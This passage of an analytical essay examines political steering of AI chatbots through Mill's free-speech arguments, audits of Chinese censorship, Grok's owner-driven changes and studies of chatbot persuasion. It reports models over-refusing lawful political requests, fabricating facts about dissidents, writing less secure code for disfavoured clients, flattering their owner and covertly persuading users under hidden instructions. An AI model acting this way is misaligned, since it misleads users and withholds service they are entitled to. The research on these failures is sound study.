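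The claim that truth-seeking belongs to people is therefore a good reason not to treat a chatbot as an oracle, but it gives us little reason to ignore training that steers the chatbot away from disfavored conclusions. The claim may also distinguish too sharply between people and machines. A model that checks a proof or looks for errors in a dataset is doing part of the search for truth, though people still have to decide whether to rely on the result.

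### Whether Mill's assumptions survive digital media

If people have to do the seeking, it matters whether they still can, and Blasi lists reasons to doubt it. Speakers compete harder for attention, so they are more tempted to exaggerate. Audiences can more easily shut out challenges to what they already believe. Someone who can't refute an argument can drown it out. And a speaker with violent aims can do damage by convincing only a tiny fraction of a huge audience.

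Blasi nevertheless concludes that *On Liberty* isn't obsolete. He reads Mill's argument as one about consequences, so if people now form their opinions less independently, that loss has to be weighed against benefits such as new voices that can find an audience and information that is much easier to look up. He also thinks that Mill protected only "thought and discussion", which excludes disinformation and harassment. Flooding and distraction are harder to exclude, because sincere opinions spread on a massive scale can have the same effect. To deal with these, Blasi relies on people's strength of character. He suggests that the open mind is the key to a society's well-being, "all the more so in periods when it is hardest to achieve". Mill was critical of his own period too. In 1836, twenty-three years before he published *On Liberty*, he complained that the world "reads too much and too quickly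 to read well".

Blasi makes a better case for Mill's ideal of open-mindedness than for his prediction of how often discussion corrects errors. Open minds may well matter more when they are rare, but that doesn't show that the prediction still holds. A developer could share the ideal and still decide that its model should protect users from bad arguments until conditions improve. *Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* argues instead that if Mill's more pessimistic remarks about human nature are right, there is good reason to tolerate even a lot of false and hateful speech. Presumably this is partly because the people who enforce restrictions share that nature.

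Blasi also draws a test for private companies from Mill, who wanted public opinion to enforce a "morality of public discussion" that condemned people for arguing dishonestly but never for the side they took. Blasi thinks social media platforms act consistently with this morality when they uphold truth-telling against disinformation. By the same standard, a developer may train a model not to invent quotations or misrepresent an opponent, whichever side it is helping, but may not train it to avoid one side's conclusion.

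### The corn dealer

Developers usually defend refusals by pointing to harm. Mill's harm principle seems to support this defense, since it lets society coerce people to prevent harm to others, though not for their own good.

Mill's main example of how this applies to speech concerns the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. He thought people should be free to publish it in a newspaper, but that the law could punish someone for delivering it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

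Scholars disagree about why the two cases differ. Blasi thinks Mill distinguished them by what the speech does rather than by how much harm it is likely to cause. The article contributes to a discussion, while the speech to the mob sets off an attack. Mill never asked whether the article might do more damage by reaching more people. Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, also reads Mill as protecting opinions that do harm, and rejects the traditional view that he derived free speech from the harm principle. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, compares Mill's policy on speech to his policy on trade. Society has authority over both and usually does best to leave them alone, but it can step in when a speaker would cause severe damage. On Riley's reading, a sufficiently dangerous opinion might therefore lose its protection, whereas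 on Blasi's it would not.

Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same text for every reader, a chatbot talks to one person at a time and may know something about that person's situation. It can explain the case against corn dealers to a student and decline to repeat it to a man who has just written that he is outside a dealer's house with a brick. That refusal is easy to defend because it withholds the argument from one conversation for a reason specific to that conversation. A developer that trained the model to refuse both people would be treating the student as if he were also about to attack a dealer.

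### Withholding a means of injury and withholding a conclusion

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon generalized Mill's example into a broader distinction in 1972. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain it by comparing someone who persuades a robber that robbing a bank is worthwhile with someone who gives him a new means of doing it. Scanlon thought the state could punish the second kind of help. But under what he called the Millian Principle, the state can't justify restricting speech by citing harm that people do merely because the speech convinced them it was worth doing. They judged the reasons for themselves and are responsible for what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes his theory as requiring a state to justify its decisions in ways that respect citizens' autonomy.

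Instructions for making weapons are the clearest case. Scanlon imagined an inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas in an ordinary kitchen, and thought the law could stop him from handing out the recipe just as it could the gas. A model that refuses to give the recipe denies the user a capability, but it can still discuss every side of whether armies should have chemical weapons, whether a government has used them, and whether the treaty against them works.

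Mill's remarks on poisons show where such refusals can go too far. He wrote that it would be right to ban poisons if people bought them only to commit murder, but they also have useful purposes, and a ban would infringe the buyer's liberty. Mill preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded who had bought the poison and why. A developer could similarly give detailed answers about toxic chemicals to laboratories whose identity it had checked, instead of refusing everyone.

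Some findings are both conclusions and means of causing harm. A result showing which mutations help a virus spread between people is a scientific claim that others should be able to check, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Withholding it from the public could be justified, but only if qualified skeptics could still examine it.

Defamation doesn't fit the distinction neatly, because a false accusation of fraud harms its target by changing what people believe. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks that AI output probably has broad constitutional protection but remains subject to defamation law. This can be reconciled with Mill's argument, because a defendant in an American court can argue that the accusation is true, and the court hears that argument before it decides. A developer should try to stop a model from inventing crimes, as Google's Gemma did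 about Senator Blackburn. But training the model never to connect a politician with a crime would also make it leave out real convictions.

The harm feared from political conclusions nearly always depends on persuasion. Mill insisted on "the fullest liberty of professing and discussing" even the doctrine that killing a tyrant is lawful. He would punish incitement to such a killing only if somebody then acted and the act was probably connected to the incitement. By this standard, a model could give the best arguments for and against tyrannicide but should not help a user find out when a particular president will be unguarded. Sunstein's legal categories separate these cases similarly, since a ban on helping with assassinations restricts a subject whatever the user's politics, while a ban on defending tyrannicide singles out a viewpoint.

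Mill applied the harm principle only to adults "in the maturity of their faculties", not to children. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) discusses a lawsuit brought by the family of a teenager who took his own life after talking to a companion chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's outputs were protected speech. Mill's argument offers the company little support, because he allowed people to protect children, and adults in great distress, from themselves. A model that refuses to encourage suicide also doesn't keep an argument from anyone in a position to weigh it.

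### Disputed medical advice

Medical advice is a harder case because a person may need only the conclusion to act. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies not to give them peanuts until age three. It withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. That year, researchers reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain, who rarely ate peanuts as infants, as among Jewish children in Israel, who ate them early. In 2015, a trial of 640 high-risk infants found that regularly eating peanut from the first year of life reduced peanut allergy at age five by about 80%.

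Suppose chatbots had existed in 2005, and the mother of a baby with severe eczema asked one about peanuts. The developer could have trained it to give only the official advice, because a baby who is already allergic can die from eating peanut. Scanlon's distinction wouldn't have helped the developer much, because the mother already had peanut butter at home and there was no recipe to withhold. Mill would leave the risk to the mother's own judgment if she were the one taking it, but the person in danger was her child, so the developer couldn't have left it to her.

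Mill's example of an unsafe bridge is more useful. If a man is about to step onto it and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back. If there is time and the danger is uncertain, they should warn him and let him decide. A chatbot nearly always has time, since it can put the warning in the same answer. In 2005 it could have given the official advice, explained that some researchers suspected that avoiding peanuts made allergies more likely, and added that nobody had tested this properly. It could also have told the mother not to give the baby peanuts at home, because a doctor could first test whether the baby was already allergic. She would probably have followed the official advice, but a pediatrician who asked the same model would have learned that the advice was in doubt.

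This is different from the claim that someone with type 1 diabetes can replace insulin with herbs. The evidence against that claim is overwhelming, and a person who acts on it may die within days. A model should say plainly that the claim is false, explain that the disease was nearly always fatal before doctors had insulin, and refuse to help anyone plan the switch. None of this keeps an argument from the user, who can still ask why some people believe in the herbs. Cosmos Institute admits that false claims can circulate widely on social media while their rebuttals go unseen, but a chatbot can put the rebuttal next to the claim.

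With the more open answer about peanuts, some parents might have ignored the warning, and a baby might have had a severe reaction. Withholding the hypothesis would also have done harm, but that harm would have been much harder to see. A reaction to peanut sends a child to the emergency room within minutes or hours, and everyone knows the cause. But it took fifteen years, and a trial by researchers who doubted the official advice, to show how many allergies early peanut eating could have prevented.

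## What steering does to a model's knowledge and truthfulness

A developer that wanted to keep the peanut hypothesis from parents in 2005 could have removed every paper about it from the pre-training data, trained the finished model not to mention it, or told the model not to in the system prompt. The mother would have received the same answer in all three cases. But a model that had learned about the hypothesis might still have used it in other answers, and a later developer could have brought it back by changing an instruction. That would not have worked on a model that had never read about it.

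Most of the evidence suggests that steering mainly changes what a model puts in its answers rather than what it knows, although that can be enough to make the answers false. Defenders of Executive Order 14319 talk about removing dogma from models, and critics worry that developers will remove facts too. Both sides tend to assume that steering changes the model's knowledge.

### How deep each method goes

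Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare methods of steering a model by how deeply they change it and who can use them. Their essay is a warning to their own field, alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that the field's methods work equally well for any purpose, so the training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb could also stop it from discussing a massacre.

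| | Filtering pre-training data | Post-training | System prompts and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | pre-training pipeline | model weights | running service |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of changing | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of the change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

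Developers filter pre-training data with keyword lists or classifiers, which are models that sort documents. A keyword list can remove most pages about a named event, while a classifier can remove a viewpoint that people express in many ways. If the filter works, the model can't produce the missing information unless later training or a prompt supplies it. But the filter has to catch indirect mentions too. Even if it removes every article on the Tiananmen Square massacre, it may miss memoirs by people who left China because of it. Few organizations can use this method, because changing the data means training the model from scratch.

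In post-training, a developer can choose the people who rate the model's answers, tell them what to prefer, or rewrite the principles that guide the training. Each of these alters the model's weights, so anyone who copies the model also copies the changes. Ball and Hackemann still consider these changes shallower than those made through the pre-training data, because further training can remove them.

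A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and can easily add a filter that checks a model's output once somebody has built one. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of President Xi Jinping with a refusal, so the model was evidently able to write the criticism. In tests with prompts on 646 politically sensitive topics, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek's programming interface, through which other software uses the company's models, sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

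A mistake in filtering the training data can last longer than one in the system prompt. A developer that regrets an instruction in the system prompt can delete it the same day. If it had filtered the peanut papers out of the training data, it would have to retrain the model, and it might never notice the mistake, because nothing in the model would contradict the official advice.

### What post-training leaves in place

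In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied how post-training changed the way Llama 3.1 8B handles party politics. Meta released this small model in versions from before and after post-training. As the model processes text, each of its 32 layers computes a list of numbers called activations. Tam read these activations with a probe, a simple classifier that earlier work had trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given random pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe at layer 18 identified the Republican one correctly about 93% of the time.

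She gave both versions of the model the beginnings of 84 sentences, on subjects from abortion to cooking steak, and used the probe to calculate a partisan score for each, with positive scores on the Republican side. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. After post-training, they ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4, less than a quarter as wide. This comparison overstates the change somewhat, because the highest score was an outlier, from a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. But the standard deviation, which depends less on extremes, also fell by more than two-thirds, from 0.235 to 0.07.

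The model's text also changed after post-training. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that Trump's presidency had been "a disaster for the environment". The post-trained model described the health plan neutrally and began listing key aspects of the presidency.

Yet the post-trained model still represented the difference between the parties, since the probe had been trained on that model. Tam also broke its activations down into 32,768 features, patterns that tend to correspond to particular kinds of text, and found five with recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Strengthening such a feature made the base model's text partisan but left the post-trained model's text balanced. She concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing the structure, so the neutrality is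 real but fragile. The structure can be reactivated, and Tam worries that a model's representation of its user's politics could reactivate it over a long conversation.

Tam's evidence comes from one small model released in 2024, and other companies' post-training may work differently. She warns that the base model's scores might not measure partisanship in the same way, because the probe was fitted to the post-trained version. The five political features were already rarely active in the base model, and one of them activated on prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

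Scores can be misleading even in the post-trained model. The average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text favored neither party. About two-thirds of this came from a constant that reflected the congressional tweets used to find the features. Most of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal, numbered lists, which Republicans in the sample had used more often.

The base model wrote like the Heritage Foundation when the prompt mentioned that group, and like the American Civil Liberties Union when the prompt mentioned it instead. This looks more like imitation than conviction, although the word "mask" suggests that the model has a real opinion underneath. A model also has to know how each party argues in order to summarize both sides. Tam's result is therefore roughly what an advocate of reticence should want, because the model keeps that knowledge while withholding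 a verdict. The result is more awkward for anyone who thinks a good score on a neutrality test means the developer has removed a bias, since later training could change the model's behavior again.

### China's mandate

China is the strongest example of a government requiring developers to steer their models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia.

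The regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse. According to Ball and Hackemann, about half of the questions for refusal concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A recommended national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology*, took effect in November 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions lists the standard's minimums as 2,000 test questions and 10,000 keywords, so either companies prepare far more than they have to or the earlier reports describe a different requirement.

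Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

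Some answers were worse than refusals. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner who called for an end to one-party rule, a Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Someone who had never heard of him might believe this. Another answer, about internet censorship, omitted the Great Firewall and praised the government for creating a clean online space. Pan and Xu rated about 22% of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan refused most often, but only about 8% of its answers were rated completely inaccurate.

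Pan and Xu stress that they can't prove that regulation caused these differences, because Chinese companies train on different text and serve different customers. But most of the gap remained when the researchers asked in English, and it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least often, came out before the Measures took effect, although its academic origins might also explain its openness.

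Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more precise test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Half the requests asked for help organizing other people, and half asked only for help expressing an opinion. The table shows how often models from four Chinese and four American developers explicitly refused in English.

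| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organizing others | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but redirected the user to official channels for petitions in Chinese cities. Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to help organize people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. The experiment doesn't show whether training data, post-training or company policy produced the pattern. The American models' refusals are harder to explain, though caution about the danger to organizers in China may account for some.

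Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without trying to organize anyone. Liu's team tested whether the models could distinguish this criticism from attempts to organize people. Three of the four would classify the same requests in Chinese, and they labeled the criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2% of the time. These models could make the distinction, but it had little effect on what they refused. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found something similar. The models in that study could all detect sensitive political content, but when asked about it in Chinese, Qwen and DeepSeek mostly produced propaganda, while GLM gave accurate facts.

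The clearest sign of withheld knowledge comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software for various clients. R1 refused 45% of the time when the client was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Before some of these refusals, R1 had already written a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's filters, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

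An audit's results also depend heavily on language. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese but only 2% in English, for example by giving heavily qualified advice or suggesting official channels. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would miss these deflections. The US standards agency NIST found that another version of Kimi, K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

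The choice of questions matters as much. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used a broader set and found that DeepSeek refused less than 3% of the time in both English and Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5 also refused some prompts about political issues. Refusals don't necessarily indicate censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates when researchers asked Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT about political figures in Russian, but in some of the answers it counted as refusals, the model said it didn't know the person.

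### State-scripted text in foreign models

A government can influence models it does not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They searched for similar passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, nearly 24% matched.

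To test the effect of such text, the team continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on little Chinese text. Training on 6,400 scripted articles made its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favorable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state media on similar events and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted articles denied it and called China a people's democracy.

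Commercial models show a related pattern. Waight and colleagues report that nine people who compared answers without knowing the language of the question rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable to China in 75.3% of cases, compared with about 50% expected under equal treatment. Across 37 countries, models also tended to favor a government more in its national language if the country had less press freedom. These comparisons can't show that state media caused the difference, since people who write in a country's language may like that country more. The Llama experiment does show that scripted text can make a model's answers more favorable, but it doesn't show an effect on accuracy.

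*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* likewise found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. The problem could be worse in smaller languages. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Chatbots that search the web can also pick up state media after training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of AI systems' citations to a country's own outlets when the question was in the national language, and 6.0% when it was in English.

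None of this required anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic to take China's side. A developer could filter scripted articles out of its training data. That would be the deepest kind of steering, but it might well make the model more truthful. Mill wanted people to hear an opinion from those who sincerely hold it, and millions of copies of a government's script don't represent millions of sincere believers. The developer could keep enough copies for the model to explain the government's position. To find the rest, the developer would need to compare texts, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

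### Steering by an owner

Elon Musk has steered xAI's chatbot Grok more openly than most owners would. In 2025, he promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Ball and Hackemann report that Grok's tone soon changed. Grok also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it toward a particular political topic.

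According to Ball and Hackemann, these shifts apparently came from the system prompt, which would explain why they happened so fast. The changes also had side effects that presumably nobody at xAI wanted. In July 2025, an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led to antisemitic tirades in which Grok praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust's death toll. This may be because people who call their own writing politically incorrect include many antisemites, so the instruction made the model more likely to imitate them.

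Reading the prompt would not always have revealed the problem. If users try to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, the version of Grok 4's prompt quoted in *Don't Change My View* (2025) lets Grok ignore them and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", which sounds much like the order's own principles. Yet *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) recounts that in November 2025 Grok was insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. Uren found this hilarious, but it made him wonder about the validity of answers that cut against Musk's interests.

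Musk has also tried to change what Grok learns. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that he invited users of his social network to submit "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning facts that are politically incorrect but true. Even if every submission were true, a model trained on facts chosen for being divisive could give a distorted picture.

xAI's model also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) opens with its account of how Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a ban on most abortions in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, whereas Grokipedia begins the sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier gave Grokipedia's sentence a probability of almost 1 that its author supported conservatives, and Wikipedia's a probability of almost 0. That seems far too confident for an accurate description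 that a liberal could also have written, but a choice of descriptions repeated over thousands of articles could add up to a slant.

Despite these efforts, Grok still leaned left on many subjects in The Washington Post's test. Musk's interventions seem to have changed Grok most on the subjects he cared about and left much of what it had learned from its training text unchanged.

### Whether steering makes a model less accurate

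Steering a model away from a true conclusion almost inevitably makes it less accurate on that subject. DeepSeek, for example, has a high rate of inaccurate answers about Chinese politics. A NIST evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST is part of a government that competes with China, but its result agrees with Pan and Xu's. Mattox and Krosse's *The Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry of Truth* cites a report in which models from more open societies were generally better at truth-seeking. All of these studies compare models that also differ in data, size and design, so they can't isolate the effect of steering.

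It is less clear whether political steering also damages a model's other work. CrowdStrike found severe security flaws in 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote when the prompt named no client. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for Tibetans. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behavior on others. R1 may have learned negative associations with Tibet and Falun Gong, which may then have affected its code.

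Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, and the numbers partly support him. The company ran 50 tasks five times in each setting, and 68 of the 250 programs were flawed in the Tibet setting, against about 48 with no client. That gap of 20 is roughly twice the normal variation from chance, and with 121 settings tested, one or two might well look that bad by luck. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. That would be harder to dismiss, but the company published few of the figures behind it.

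Huawei, by contrast, reported little loss of performance after it and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to avoid politically sensitive and harmful content. According to a September 2025 Reuters report by Eduardo Baptista, Huawei said the new model was "nearly 100% successful" at this and performed less than 1% worse than the original. Comparing a model with its retrained version is closer to a direct test than comparing models from different companies. But the figures are Huawei's own, and an average over general tasks could hide the kind of damage CrowdStrike looked for, which appeared only when a prompt contained certain words. The model's success at avoiding the content also dropped to 40% when testers disguised their requests, which suggests that the training had left much of its knowledge in place.

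In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained models for truthfulness and found the modest left lean described earlier. They also examined existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. These leaned left too, and the lean was stronger in larger models. The experiment doesn't show that making a model politically neutral would make it less truthful, because it didn't train models for neutrality and then measure their truthfulness. The datasets of true statements may also contain more facts that favor the left than a fair sample would.

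None of these studies measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence in each, about 70 should be right. Steering could damage calibration without changing what the model knows, because rewarding firm answers on one disputed subject might teach the model to be too confident about others.

A researcher could test this with two copies of an open base model. Both would receive the same post-training, but one would also receive a few thousand examples steering it away from a conclusion. The researcher would then compare the copies' accuracy and calibration on the steered subject, on neighboring subjects, and on unrelated work such as coding. Running the test with a true conclusion and again with a false one would help separate the effect of steering from the effect of teaching a falsehood.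 The test would cost far less than training a model from scratch, and legislators would learn more from it than from another comparison between Chinese and American chatbots.

### Limiting a censor's use of these methods

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because the same methods prevent serious harm, but they want researchers to plan for deliberate misuse. They define this as steering that violates internationally recognized human rights, or that serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see it. By this definition, China's refusal lists are clearly misuse, and at least some of the changes to Grok probably are.

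They want developers to disclose their training data, policies and methods, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure won't work where the state is the censor or the developer is beyond the law's reach, so they also call for tests that outsiders can run without a company's help. Existing tests mostly cover China or the American left and right, and they want tests for authoritarian tendencies and for bias in political disputes worldwide. Liu's results suggest that such tests should run in several languages and count deflections as well as refusals.

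Ball and Hackemann also want to preserve competition among models, so that users can leave one that suppresses information. Competition helps less if the rival models learned from the same state-scripted text. It can also fail if developers apply the rules of one large, strict market to everyone, which critics of the American order fear will happen with federal requirements. Ball and Hackemann also propose teaching people to recognize manipulation, and ask researchers to write honestly about how others could misuse their work instead of adding a routine ethics statement.

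Ball and Hackemann consider two groups of critics. The first would stop alignment research altogether, and might see the tricks that get around a model's restrictions as a safeguard for freedom, like virtual private networks for people behind a national firewall. The second thinks the danger is exaggerated, because a government can ban foreign models and courts in democracies protect speech. Ball and Hackemann reply that such protection depends on a strong rule of law, and that in the United States the First Amendment might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

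Open weights are another check, because other developers can build on a model and change how it behaves. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model derived from it that acknowledged the evidence. But a service in China would still have to pass the regulator's assessment before offering the derived model to the public.

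## Whether steered answers narrow what people collectively know

A developer could train its model to avoid a true conclusion without making society more ignorant. The steering does lasting damage only if people consult the model, its answers change what they believe, many people's beliefs shift in the same direction, and the resulting errors go uncorrected. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

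### Why it matters that errors are shared

Suppose the eleven members of a town council have to decide whether a factory's waste is killing the fish in a river. If each member judges independently and has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time, because six or more members seldom make the same mistake.

Now suppose they all ask the same AI model, which is right 70% of the time on questions like this, and adopt its answer. Each member is right more often than before, but the council is right only 70% of the time instead of 75%, because all eleven votes now depend on one answer. And if the waste is to blame but the developer has trained the model never to give that answer, all eleven members will be wrong.

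In practice, only some members would defer to the model. The table shows how often the majority is right as more of them do.

| Members who adopt the model's answer | Majority right on an ordinary question | Majority right when the model avoids the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 78% | 48% |
| 4 | 73% | 16% |
| 6 or more | 70% | 0% |

On ordinary questions, a council where two members follow the model does slightly better than one where nobody does, so the example counts only against too many people deferring to the same model. When the model avoids the right answer, far fewer followers are enough to do damage. With four followers, the other seven members reason as well as before, but at least six of them must vote for the right answer for it to win.

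The example leaves out discussion, which was Mill's remedy. A member who had tested the water could show the others her results and change ten votes. It also assumes there is only one model. If the members used eleven different models that were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. Whether steered answers narrow what people collectively know therefore depends largely on how much people defer to models and whether different models make different mistakes.

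### How far a chatbot can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

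The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points. That is a lot for one short chat, though the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of repeated chats would accumulate.

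Models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, whereas tailoring the argument to the person never added more than one point. Hackenburg's team also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching one version of GPT-4o. An organization could therefore persuade people this effectively without owning a leading model.

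The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under most instructions but 62% when it was told to argue with facts and evidence. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

However, the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that a steered model could move people just as far with accurate facts that all favor one side. Participants also rated policies, not facts, so the results can't show whether they moved toward or away from the truth.

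### What happens in ordinary use

These participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and file uploads, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

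Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views are spread. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance.

This was mainly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. Users were mostly interested in things other than politics. Immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject heard the arguments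 more than twice as often, and their views changed no more than other people's. Passing mentions probably don't persuade many people.

This is good evidence that a company would have trouble changing many minds by slipping a political message into unrelated chats. It is weaker evidence about a model that leaves a conclusion out, because the omission takes effect whenever a user asks about the subject, and the user has no odd remark to notice. Velez and colleagues also argued against whatever each person already believed, pushing supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a developer that steers its model away from one conclusion pushes everyone the same way.

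A smaller test within the same project comes closer to steering. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, it gave a favorable view without saying it was taking a side, and for others it weighed the benefits and harms. The one-sided conversations moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced ones, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about half the effect of the openly persuasive conversation. So when people do bring up a subject, a slanted answer can change what they think of it, at least for a few weeks.

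Few people ask about any particular political question, but a developer can also steer a model on medicine, history or science. Even a rare question can matter when a journalist or legislator asks it, because their mistake will reach many people who never used the model.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If everyone used the same model, everyone would share its errors. But several companies offer competing models, so the question is whether those models differ enough for one to reveal another's mistakes.

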